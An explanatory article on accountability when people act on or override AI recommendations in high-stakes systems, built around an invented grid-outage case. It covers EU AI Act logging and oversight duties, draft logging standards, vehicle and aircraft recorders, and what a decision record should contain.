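# Accountability for AI recommendations and human overrides in high-stakes systems

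## What does accountability mean when a person acts on an AI recommendation?

In many high-stakes workplaces, an artificial intelligence (AI) system gives advice and a person decides what to do with it. Software marks a possible haemorrhage on a head scan, and a radiologist decides whether to report one. A collision-prediction tool proposes a new path for an aircraft, and a controller decides whether to pass it on to the pilot. Courts and public offices use similar systems to score risks. Harm can result whether the person follows the advice or departs from it. Accountability here means that someone must explain the decision afterwards and may face consequences for it. This requires a record of what the system advised and what the person did, a way for people to report faults in the system, and a division of responsibility that withstands outside scrutiny.

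Power grids, railways and air traffic control are good places to study the question, because people have traditionally run them and AI is now entering their control rooms. AI4REALNET, an EU- and Swiss-funded research project, develops AI for these networks. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official CORDIS report for the year to September 2025, describes three levels of control that the researchers envisage: full human control, "co-learning" between people and AI, and full control by a trustworthy AI system. They test their systems in simulators, using 12 scenarios and 62 performance indicators.

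Some tools are now used outside simulators. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. GridOptions shows evidence for and against several possible actions, so the person on duty does more than accept or reject a single proposal. LF Energy (2026), an open-source foundation for the power sector, scheduled a talk for September 2026 on AINETUS, another set of AI assistants for grid operation.

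### An invented case from a grid control room

In an invented case, a power line is carrying 108% of its rating at 14:02:10. The AI assistant in the control room recommends splitting a busbar, predicts that this will reduce the loading to 91%, and gives a confidence of 0.82. At 14:03:25 the dispatcher rejects the recommendation and cuts generation by 60 MW instead. At 14:09 the line trips and 20,000 customers lose power.

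A power line's rating is the most it can carry continuously without overheating. Above 100% of this rating, the line heats up and sags. Engineers call such an overload congestion. The dispatcher directs the flow of power from the control room and usually has only minutes to deal with a small overload.

A busbar is a heavy conductor inside a substation to which several lines and generators connect. Splitting it means opening a switch so that one connection point becomes two. Electricity then takes different routes and some of it leaves the overloaded line, without any power station changing its output. The 91% is the AI's forecast of the loading after the split. The confidence of 0.82 is the system's estimate of the probability that its output is correct. If the scores are reliable, about 82 of every 100 outputs with that score are correct. The score is hard to use because "correct" could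 mean that the loading will fall to roughly 91%, that it will fall below 100%, or that no better action exists.

Cutting generation is another way to tackle the same overload. When a dispatcher cuts 60 megawatts (MW, or millions of watts) at one power station, another has to make up the difference to keep supply and demand in balance, which engineers call redispatch. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) treats a change in the network's layout, such as a busbar split, as a way to avoid costlier redispatch or, in the worst case, load shedding, which means disconnecting some customers on purpose. So the AI proposed the cheaper kind of remedy and the dispatcher chose the more expensive one. The invented assistant resembles one that AI4REALNET's industrial partners specified, which would monitor the grid, send alerts with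 confidence levels and recommend layout changes or redispatch.

A line trips when protective equipment disconnects it automatically. The trip does not prove that the dispatcher should have followed the recommendation. Only the part of the 60 MW that had been flowing over this line would relieve it, and we don't know that share. Nobody carried out the split, so the 91% remains a forecast. The overload or a lightning strike may have caused the trip. Who should answer for the outage depends on much more than the five clock times and percentages in the case.

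### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an individual or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. "Accountability" is often used more loosely, as general praise for good organisations. Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed his narrower meaning as one that an observer can check.

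In this model, giving an account usually has three stages: the actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor, and the forum judges. If the dispatcher writes a paragraph about the outage and files it where nobody looks, there is a report, but nobody has held the dispatcher to account. If the grid company's safety board reads the paragraph, asks why the dispatcher rejected the split, and can order retraining or commend the decision, all the elements of accountability are present.

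Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of facing them distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. The forum need not impose any. He also avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. The forum can also leave action to another body, as when an audit office exposes mismanagement and parliament applies pressure. The later *An Interactionist View of Accountability* has the same three steps, with consequences that may be positive or negative.

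Two practical difficulties follow from the definition, and both are worse when software takes part. Bovens calls the first the problem of many eyes. Different forums want different information and apply different standards, so a regulator may find that a dispatcher broke no rule while professional peers find the same decision careless. The second, the problem of many hands, is that an outsider can rarely tell who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. With an AI recommendation, the contributors include people who chose the training data years earlier and have never seen the control room. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, start with its most senior official, pick any member to answer for everyone, or judge each person on their own contribution. Bovens considers individual judgement the fairest of these, but it requires the forum to find out what each person did, which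 holding the organisation to account does not.

### Responsibility, liability and transparency

Responsibility is a broader idea than accountability. It can mean a duty ("the dispatcher is responsible for this region") or a moral link between a person and an outcome, and neither requires a forum to answer to. A dispatcher may feel responsible for an outage even if nobody has asked for an explanation. Conversely, a dispatcher can give a full account to a board and not be blamed. The two words overlap in everyday use and in other languages. Bovens (2007), in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance*, points out that Dutch distinguishes *verantwoordelijkheid* from *verantwoording*, although both derive from the verb meaning "to answer".

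Legal liability is a duty under law to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It is one consequence an actor may face, and courts are one kind of forum. Bovens regards legal accountability as the least ambiguous kind because courts apply detailed standards from statutes and precedents. Liability can arise with very little account-giving, for instance where the law makes a company pay for damage even if no one there did anything wrong.

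Transparency means that information is open to view. This helps a forum hold people to account, but it does not make anyone examine the information. A grid company could publish every override from the past year on its website and still not be accountable for them if nobody reviewed them.

Accountability also differs from control. A stop button or a rule that two people must approve a switching action directs conduct beforehand. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, although people who expect questions tend to adjust what they do in advance. Giving a person the power to intervene in an AI system provides control. Accountability also requires somebody to ask afterwards how that person used that power, yet organisations often present "human oversight" as if it were enough.

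### The parties

| Party | Meaning | In the grid case |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name | The company behind the assistant |
| Deployer | The organisation that uses the AI system under its own authority, usually the human operator's employer | The grid company |
| Human operator | The person who receives an AI recommendation and can accept, change or reject it | The dispatcher |
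| AI system | The software that produces the recommendation | The assistant |
| Affected person | Someone who bears the result without making the decision | Each customer without supply |
| Auditor | Someone who examines records and practice against a stated standard and did not make the decisions | An outside examiner |
| Authority | A public body with legal power to demand answers or impose measures | The energy regulator |

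Here, "human operator" means the person who receives the recommendation. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, uses "operator" more broadly, to include providers, deployers and others. An AI system that carries out actions itself, for example by opening the switch, is an AI agent.

Several parties can be both forum and actor. The grid company, for example, is a forum when it questions its dispatcher and an actor when the regulator questions it. The assistant is never an actor in Bovens's sense, because he reserves that role for individuals and organisations. Software can generate an explanation of its output that may be useful as evidence, but it cannot be fined or lose a licence.

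The people affected by a decision are in the weakest position to hold anyone accountable for it. Bovens doubts that reporting to citizens and interest groups always makes an agency accountable, because these groups often have no way to judge the agency or impose consequences on it. A customer who lost supply can complain, but usually needs a regulator or a court to get an answer.

### What the human operator can do

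"Accept or reject" is too short a list. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, worked through the example of air traffic control, where a controller who receives an AI recommendation can:

- accept it as it stands;
- modify it, for instance by adjusting a parameter of the proposed solution;
- override it and act on their own judgement;
- seek verification from a pilot, a supervisor or ground staff;
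- disable a particular AI function for a time and go back to manual procedures;
- escalate the problem to technical support on call, or log it for later evaluation.

Their general model of oversight adds the option of doing nothing, which is easy to forget and awkward to record. Gaube and colleagues note that air traffic control systems log voice communications and every action controllers take, but a controller who lets a recommendation lapse takes no action. The controller may have deliberately decided to wait, been distracted, or never had the alert appear on the screen.

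An override is a human decision to reject, replace or reverse what the AI system recommended or did, so the dispatcher's choice at 14:03:25 counts as one. In the 75 seconds before that choice, the dispatcher could have phoned the substation or checked nothing, and a forum would judge those two cases very differently.

A person may be unable to use the options they formally have. Gaube and colleagues say that intervention depends on the overseer's authority, skill, willingness and grasp of the situation, and on whether the action is feasible at that moment, given its cost and the time available. They warn that poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. Roles can also overlap. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool may also oversee it, and in their hiring example, having two formally designated overseers created a risk that each would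 leave the problem to the other.

### Logs, audit trails and audits

A log is a time-stamped record of events that a system produces automatically. In the grid case, it might contain one line each for the recommendation, the rejection and the change in generation. An audit trail links logs with human records so that an outsider can reconstruct one decision from input to outcome. To build one, the grid company would have to connect those lines with the measurements the AI received, the dispatcher's reason and the later trip. In an audit, someone who did not make the decisions checks audit trails and practice against a stated standard.

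A large log may be far from an audit, though people often treat it as nearly one. Millions of entries are of little use if nobody can match the recommendation to the action that followed it. Even a good audit trail supplies only the information needed for Bovens's first stage. The auditor must still ask questions and make a judgement, and consequences usually depend on whoever receives the auditor's findings.

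### The European assessment list and its gaps

*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* combined several of these ideas into one checklist in 2020. It came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body that the European Commission had set up in 2018. Organisations use the list to assess themselves against seven requirements, the last of which is accountability.

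The group's accountability questions fall under two headings, one of which is auditability. Here the group asks whether an organisation has mechanisms that make the AI system easier to audit, such as traceable development, known sources of training data and logs of the system's processes and outcomes. It also asks whether independent third parties can audit the system, and holds that they should be able to when an application affects fundamental rights, including safety-critical applications. Auditability need not mean publishing business models or intellectual property.

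Under risk management, the group asks whether third parties have a process for reporting potential vulnerabilities, risks or biases, and whether the organisation revises its risk management in response. Third parties include suppliers, distributors, workers, end-users and the people the system affects. They should be able to report a problem before it hurts anyone. For example, dispatchers who notice that the assistant is too confident on hot afternoons should be able to say so before a line trips. The group also calls for protection for whistle-blowers, trade unions and others who raise legitimate concerns, and for mechanisms of redress when harm occurs.

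The accountability questions leave most practical decisions to the organisation. They do not specify what a log entry must contain, how long to keep it, or whether to record the human operator's reasons alongside the system's output. They also do not specify who must receive a report or set a deadline for an answer. There is no forum, because the organisation puts the questions to itself, and the expert group expressly does not guarantee that a system assessed this way is trustworthy. Binding duties to keep logs come from legislation rather than from these questions.

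Some of the vagueness is deliberate, because the group wanted organisations in very different sectors to adapt the list. Bayerl (2026) gives some support for that choice in *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition*, which compared the list with 12 ethics principles that emerged from six European use cases. The two generally agreed well, but the emphasis on particular points, including auditability, varied with the setting. Leyli-abadi and colleagues conclude that both the list and the AI Act still need to be made more specific to critical infrastructure. The grid company could answer yes to both auditability questions and still have no record of why its dispatcher preferred 60 MW to the split.

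## What must be recorded under current law and standards?

The EU AI Act sets binding duties to log what AI systems it classes as "high-risk" do, but none of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Most of the required logging concerns the software's behaviour. The log must identify the people who checked the result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a watch-list.

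### Which systems must keep logs, and from when

A system can become high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including remote biometric identification, decisions about public benefits, assistance to judges, and safety components in the supply of electricity. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment.

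The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, sets the current dates for Annex III systems. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. Many guides still give the original date of 2 August 2026, when other parts of the Act did start to apply. The regulation's recitals cite late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, which contain the main duties on logs and oversight.

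| System | Where the Act lists it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Tool that assesses claims for public benefits | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component in electricity supply | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a medical device that needs third-party assessment | Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety component in machinery | Annex I, Section B | Through the machinery rules, by 2 August 2028 |

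Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the recitals, one such unit is enough to exempt all later units of the same type and model. A company that sells its first grid assistant in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design for years without the logging the Act requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if their design has not changed.

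The invented grid assistant may not have to keep logs. The duty applies only if the assistant falls under Annex III as a "safety component", a term the 2026 amendment narrowed. The term now excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance or performance optimisation, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A provider might market the assistant as a way to save on redispatch, but a regulator might still consider it a safety component because bad advice about an overloaded line can black out a hospital.

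The rules for products are also still changing. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where product laws in Section A of Annex I protect people well enough to replace particular duties in the AI Act. It may limit Articles 12, 14 and 19 in this way, but not Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties. Machinery is now in Section B, so most of the Act does not apply to it directly. The Commission must write equivalents of Articles 12, 14 and 19 into the machinery rules, but the amendment doesn't list Article 26 among the provisions to carry over. A factory's duty to keep the logs of an AI-controlled machine may therefore have to come from another source.

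### What Article 12 requires in the log

*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The provider must build this capability into the system. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change after sale that affects its compliance or purpose. They must also help the provider monitor the system once it is in use and help the deployer monitor its operation.

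Article 12 gives these three purposes but, for most systems, does not specify which events to log. In the grid case, the provider could easily justify logging the 108% loading, the recommended busbar split and the forecast of 91%. The case for logging the dispatcher's rejection at 14:03:25 is less clear. Logging overrides is useful for monitoring, because if dispatchers begin to reject most of the assistant's proposed splits, something may be wrong with it. But a provider that logs only inputs, outputs and errors could also claim to serve all three purposes, and the article does not plainly rule that out.

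The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification. Here the log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item exists because Article 14 bars deployers from acting on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

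Even this list doesn't require a record of what each person who verified a match concluded, or why, although it does require their identities. It also leaves out the input data from searches that found no match, which an auditor would need to estimate how often the system misses someone it should have found.

### The power to override, without a duty to record it

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stop it. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They also need to be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it.

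Article 14 does not require anyone to record that a person used these powers. A reject button on the dispatcher's screen would help satisfy the article, but whether the click is logged depends on Article 12 and on how the provider interprets its three purposes. The dispatcher's reason for rejecting the split is even less clearly covered, because Article 12 concerns events that the system records automatically, and a reason is recorded only if someone enters it.

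The lack of a general list of human actions to record could be defended, because Article 12 applies to systems ranging from exam-marking software to border control, and a fixed list would suit some of these settings badly. But the same law contains such a list for biometrics, so legislators could evidently write one where they thought the stakes justified it. Several scholars and practitioners argue that other high-stakes decisions need a fuller record too.

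### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024), requires providers to keep automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty, with the same minimum period.

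Who must keep which logs therefore depends on who controls them. If the grid company runs the assistant on its own servers, it keeps the logs. If the provider runs the assistant as an online service, the provider may hold the logs, and the grid company has to secure access to them by contract. Article 13 helps a little by requiring the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 21 lets a competent authority obtain logs from the provider on a reasoned request.

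An inquiry can take longer than six months. Suppose the line in the grid case trips on 10 January 2028. A company that keeps logs only for the minimum period could delete this one on 10 July, perhaps before an investigator has asked for it. The company would have to argue that six months suits the purpose of a grid assistant, which would be hard if its own outage inquiries usually take a year. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for much longer, ten years after they put a system on the market. Years later, a court might therefore be able to learn how the assistant worked but not what it recommended on the afternoon the line tripped.

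The rest of Article 26 concerns the people and the organisation around the system. The deployer must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- use the system according to its instructions and monitor how it operates;
- tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use, if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when people use it as instructed;
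- inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

The deployer must also report serious incidents, a duty that Article 73 of the EU AI Act develops for providers. Overseers must have "authority", which implies that a purely formal power to override is not enough. A deployer would need staffing records, training records and written procedures to show that it had met this requirement, because the automatic logs wouldn't show it.

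Stricter rules also apply when police use biometric identification after the event, for example on stored footage. The police must document each use in the relevant police file and, on request, give the market surveillance and data protection authorities access to that documentation, except for sensitive operational data. They must also submit annual reports to these authorities. The Act therefore requires some deployers to keep a record beyond the system's own log, but this particular duty applies only to a narrow group.

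### The draft European standard on logging

The Act leaves the technical detail to voluntary standards. Once the EU cites a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Most providers are therefore likely to log what the standard specifies.

The draft standard intended for Article 12 is prEN 18229-1, dated May 2026. It is the logging part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). The draft defines an event as any change of state or a change in a particular set of circumstances. A note adds that an expected change that does not occur is also an event. This could cover a controller letting a recommendation lapse without acting, provided someone specified beforehand that a response was due. The draft's own examples are more mechanical: changes in sensor values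 and other inputs, in performance or accuracy, in security status, and in the quality and integrity of data.

Under Article 12, traceability has a narrower meaning than in everyday use. It is the ability to reconstruct from the automatic logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. In the grid case, a log could meet this test by showing that the assistant ran the approved software on the right kind of data, without showing how the dispatcher judged the advice. The definition also does not include the deployer, the courts or the people affected among those who should be able to use the logs this way.

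How much traceability a system needs depends on the harm it might cause. The provider must work out which additional requirements follow from each hazardous situation it has identified. If the harm would be irreversible, the logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which can take far longer than six months. For example, a patient may not find out for a year or two that an AI tool missed a tumour on a scan.

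"Harm" here means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure count only if they can lead to one of these. For example, a blackout that could cut power to a patient's ventilator at home would count, but not one that only stopped a factory's production for a day.

CEN's draft groups the events to log into five classes:

- events that help to analyse hazardous situations that can be relevant to an AI system presenting a risk;
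- other events that help to analyse hazardous situations of this kind, or ones that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- events that may indicate a substantial modification;
- events for the provider's post-market monitoring;
- events that help the deployer to monitor the system's operation.

An override would fit best in the last two. The draft also calls for continual reassessment of which events to log, so a provider that left overrides out at launch would have to reconsider that choice. Biometric identification systems have their own requirements, which follow the four items in Article 12. They are the only systems for which the draft has a heading on the people involved in reviewing results.

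### The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970

CEN's draft builds on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, which covers logging in AI systems anywhere and for any purpose, from debugging to redress for users. A log entry can have a timestamp, a source identifier, an event type code, the data itself and a severity level. "User override event" is one of the draft's three examples of event types. The draft also allows manual entries, including annotations, so a dispatcher's typed reason could be a proper log entry.

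It is harder to say whether the standard would require such an entry. Standards writers use "shall" for requirements and "can" for possibilities, and the passages about overrides use "can". But elsewhere the standard uses "shall" to require providers to log events that a "controller" causes or observes. A controller is an authorised human or other external agent who compares the system's output with what was expected and takes corrective action. A dispatcher who rejects a split and cuts generation instead seems to fit this definition. But the provider selects the relevant events according to risk, so it could still leave out overrides it considers harmless.

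Three kinds of trigger start an entry:

- **Operation.** Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes.
- **Automated monitoring.** Signs of an adversarial attack, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, or model drift, which is a gradual change in how well the model fits the world.
- **Human oversight.** Manual interventions and audits.

The German engineering association VDE summarised the draft's later clauses in *EU AI Act* (2025). The information to log includes error codes and messages, their severity and impact, and what happened after the failure, such as retries, fallbacks, warnings to users and recovery. It also includes timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The emphasis is on malfunctions. An override of a system that is working normally produces no error code, and VDE lists no field for the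 person's reason for overriding it.

A governance scheme determines who may read, write or delete logs. Outsiders may see the logs only if they have the necessary permissions and can guarantee to store the data securely and delete it when they no longer need it. These restrictions protect personal data and trade secrets, but they also mean that a customer who lost power could not use the standard to demand the log and would need a right from some other source.

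The draft's introduction acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that logging can slow the system and add costs. Providers must document how they chose the events to log and how the system reacts if the log memory fills up. An explanation of why overrides are missing from a log could be almost as useful to an auditor as the entries.

Neither standard was final in mid-2026. The vote on an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 was due to close on 10 February 2026. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out to CEN's members for comment. The European catalogue lists planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. If those dates hold, providers of Annex III systems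 will have about six months to apply the finished texts before 2 December 2027.

### Recorders in automated cars and aircraft

Car regulators settled a similar question earlier and more concretely. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets international rules for automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control the speed of a car without the driver's input. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. Either the car or the driver is in control at any moment, so after a crash the manufacturer and the driver each have a reason to blame the other. The regulation therefore requires every car with such a system to carry a data storage system for automated driving.

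This device records when the driver activates the system. When the system deactivates, the device records whether the driver used the dedicated control or overrode the system through the steering wheel, accelerator or brake. It also records each "transition demand", a signal for the driver to take over, and its cause, which may be a planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned event, an unresponsive driver, a driver who has left the seat or unbuckled, a system failure, or the driver's use of a pedal. Other recorded events are emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, severe failures, and moments when the system reduced or suppressed the driver's input.

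Each entry contains the type of event, the reason if there is one, the date, and the time to within a second. The software version that was running must also be identifiable. The data must survive a severe crash and a loss of power, and the manufacturer must protect the device against manipulation. When storage is full, new entries replace the oldest.

| | AI Act, Article 12 (most systems) | UN Regulation 157 |
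|---|---|---|
| Choice of events | Provider chooses, guided by three purposes | Fixed list |
| Human override | Not listed | Recorded, with the control the driver used |
| Request for a human to take over | Not listed | Recorded, with its cause |
| Software version | Not listed | Identifiable for each entry |

The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Act, because a car has few controls and a driver's override is a physical movement that a sensor can detect, whereas a radiologist who disagrees with a scan-reading tool may simply write a different report. The car's record is also limited to reasons that fit categories the machine can recognise, so it can show that the driver grabbed the wheel at 17:42:08 but not that she had seen a child near the kerb. Still, the regulation shows that lawmakers can require a log of human overrides, with times and causes, when they know in advance what the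 dispute will be about. The AI Act's logging rules do not apply directly to cars, which come under Section B of Annex I.

Aircraft have carried recorders for much longer. The flight data recorder on a large airliner keeps at least the last 25 hours of measurements, including whether the autopilot was engaged and in which mode. The cockpit voice recorder captures what the pilots said to each other, which is the closest any of these regimes comes to requiring a record of people's reasons. Retention has been its weak point. After a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in January 2024, investigators found that the voice recorder, which kept only two hours of audio, had overwritten the event. Congress passed a law that year to extend the period to 25 hours on large passenger aircraft.

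### Comparable duties in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 12. Its record-keeping duties come from sector-specific rules, few of which cover what a person did with an AI recommendation.

For cars, the federal regulation Part 563 specifies what an event data recorder must capture around a crash, such as speed and braking, but does not require manufacturers to fit one. California's Vehicle Code goes further for autonomous vehicles, requiring them to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be preserved for three years, six times the AI Act's minimum. The requirement covers only crashes, not ordinary handovers between car and driver.

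The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) directs federal agencies to monitor "high-impact" AI and to provide human oversight and a way to appeal. It does not require them to log individual overrides.

The closest American parallel is in health care. HTI-1, a federal rule of January 2024 on certifying health record software, required certified products to let users give feedback on decision support and export that feedback. The exported data had to include the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and any comment the user made. This is close to a record of one recommendation and one response. However, the requirement covered decision support based on fixed clinical rules, not predictive tools that learn from data. It also applied only to what the software could do, so a hospital could buy a certified product without making its doctors explain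 why they dismissed an alert.

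## What should the record of one decision contain?

Current law lets most providers choose what their logs contain, and engineers' lists of log fields tend to describe the software better than the person using it. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks companies' answers to questionnaires about the EU AI Act. It treats six log fields as mandatory: the AI system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. None of these covers what was on the dispatcher's screen in the invented outage, or why the dispatcher rejected the busbar split.

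A useful starting point for the record is what an investigator would need to know after harm has occurred: what information the AI system had, what it advised, what the person saw, what they could have done, what they did and why, and what happened next.

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) proposes a test for the answers in a record. A reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see how far anyone may rely on it, work through it again, and challenge it. The contents must also be true. Brandes derives ten questions that a record must answer by asking which of these four uses would fail if one answer were missing. The same removal test works for single fields.

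### What the AI system had and what it advised

The first fields identify the AI system, its model version and its settings at the time. If the provider updates the assistant a week after the outage, an investigator who reruns the case without this information may be testing different software. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes MedLog, a protocol that creates a nine-field record, including the model version, each time a person or another program uses a medical AI model. The researchers tried it in four deployments in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam.

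The record should also show which inputs the AI used. Grid measurements or scanner images can be too large to copy into every record, so the record may hold a pointer to where the organisation stores them. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI that coordinates clinical care, adds a hash, which is a short code computed from the data. If the data later change, they no longer match the code.

The record should also include the age of each input. At the University Hospital of Bern, Noori and colleagues used MedLog to monitor BEACON, an AI model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. As the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew from under two hours to over 22 hours, BEACON's predicted risk fell, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Bedside staff could not see this pattern, and nobody could have found it in a log of predictions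 alone.

Along with the recommended action, the record should state which event the confidence score refers to and give the range of likely results. Futurium's *Article 14 at runtime*, a community post that does not represent the European Commission's view, gives the example of a risk score of 0.4, which an overseer can rely on much more if the likely range is 0.35 to 0.45 than if it is 0.15 to 0.85. The record should also include the options the system ranked lower, because a forum will ask whether the person had a better choice.

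### What the person saw and what they could have done

What the user sees on screen can differ from what the system produced. James Alan Miller, an editor at the trade publication TechTarget, gives the example of a hiring manager who may make the final choice after reading only the AI's summary of an interview. An investigator needs to know which figures were on the screen, which were behind a closed panel, and when each appeared. *ANASSA* (2026), an architecture for AI that works with spatial data, includes the "evidence viewed" in its record of a human approval. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) includes the "information presented", which is easier to capture because software can log what it displays, while an open panel is only indirect evidence that someone read it.

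A record without display times can mislead. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), clinicians made decisions about simulated medical emergencies, and in some cases a recommendation appeared at the end of the voiceover. Participants answered and moved on before it appeared in 103 of 306 decisions with a correct recommendation and 31 of 102 with an incorrect one. If a log held only the recommendation and the answer, these decisions would look like acceptances or overrides, even though the participants never saw the advice. An investigator would also need the display times to identify the 69 cases in which participants answered wrongly after correct advice had appeared.

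The record must also identify the person and what they had authority to do at that moment. A dispatcher who needs a supervisor's approval to split a busbar has fewer options than the screen shows. Identifying one person can be difficult. Noori and colleagues find it easier in an outpatient clinic than on a ward where a team shares the work. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that introduced logging partly to comply with Article 12 but tracked only which customer organisation had used its system. To identify individual overseers, the company would have had to change its login and logging software, which might have reduced the overseers' privacy.

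Timing fields record when the recommendation appeared, how long the person had to act, and how long each option takes to carry out. Workload fields record what else needed the person's attention. *LAAF* (2026) reports from earlier research that reviewers tend to sign off without real scrutiny when they have too much to check or when the AI's output is very fluent. Knowing the workload helps a forum determine whether a dispatcher was careless or the control room was understaffed.

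### What the person did, why, and what followed

The action field should cover acceptance, rejection and changes to the recommendation, as well as phone calls, other checks and requests for help. The reason should be specific enough for someone else to check. The outcome may arrive hours or years later, so the organisation must be able to add it to an existing record. MedLog does this by giving each record an identifier when the model starts work and attaching later messages to that identifier. Noori and colleagues also allow for a note on how strongly a recommendation is linked to an outcome; in the grid case, the link is weak.

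A completed record for the outage could look like this. The details that go beyond the original case are also invented.

| Field | Entry for 10 January 2028 |
|---|---|
| System and version | Grid assistant, version 3.2, standard settings |
| Inputs | Line at 108%; oldest measurement 25 seconds old; no data on the mechanical condition of switches; pointer to stored measurements |
| Output | Split the busbar at substation B; forecast loading 91%, likely range 86–97%; confidence 0.82 that loading will fall below 100% |
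| Alternatives | Cut generation by 60 MW: forecast 102%. Do nothing: forecast 109% |
| Display | From 14:02:12: the split, 91% and 0.82. Range and alternatives in a closed panel, which the dispatcher did not open |
| Operator and authority | Dispatcher 17; may cut up to 100 MW alone; needs the supervisor's approval to split a busbar; supervisor in the room |
| Timing | Line may run at 108% until 14:12; split takes about 2 minutes after approval |
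| Workload | Four other open alarms; seventh hour of the shift |
| Action | 14:02:40: 32-second call to a technician at substation B. 14:03:25: rejected the split and ordered a 60 MW cut |
| Coded reason | 14:03:25: "Equipment condition" |
| Free-text reason | 14:41: "Switch at B stuck in Friday's test. Technician couldn't confirm the repair." |
| Outcome | 14:08: line at 103%. 14:09: line tripped; 20,000 customers lost power. Cause not established by 17 January |

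From the bare facts, the dispatcher seemed to have rejected the cheaper remedy for no reason. With the fuller record, an investigator can compare the stated reason with Friday's test report and with the phone call, which came before the decision. The investigator can also ask why the line tripped three minutes before the time limit for the overload ran out. Either the limit was too generous or something else contributed.

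### What nobody can conclude when a field is missing

If the grid company had kept everything except the display, an investigator would still see the forecast that a 60 MW cut would leave the line at 102%. The investigator would probably assume that the dispatcher had read the forecast and knowingly chosen a remedy that would not clear the overload. The display field shows that the forecast was in a closed panel. The dispatcher may still deserve criticism for not opening the panel, but the provider would also have to explain why its designers put the forecast there.

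The record needs timing fields to show whether the dispatcher had time to carry out the split. The dispatcher had 9 minutes and 48 seconds after the recommendation appeared, and needed an approval and about two minutes of switching. If the limit had been 90 seconds, the assistant would have recommended something no one could finish in time.

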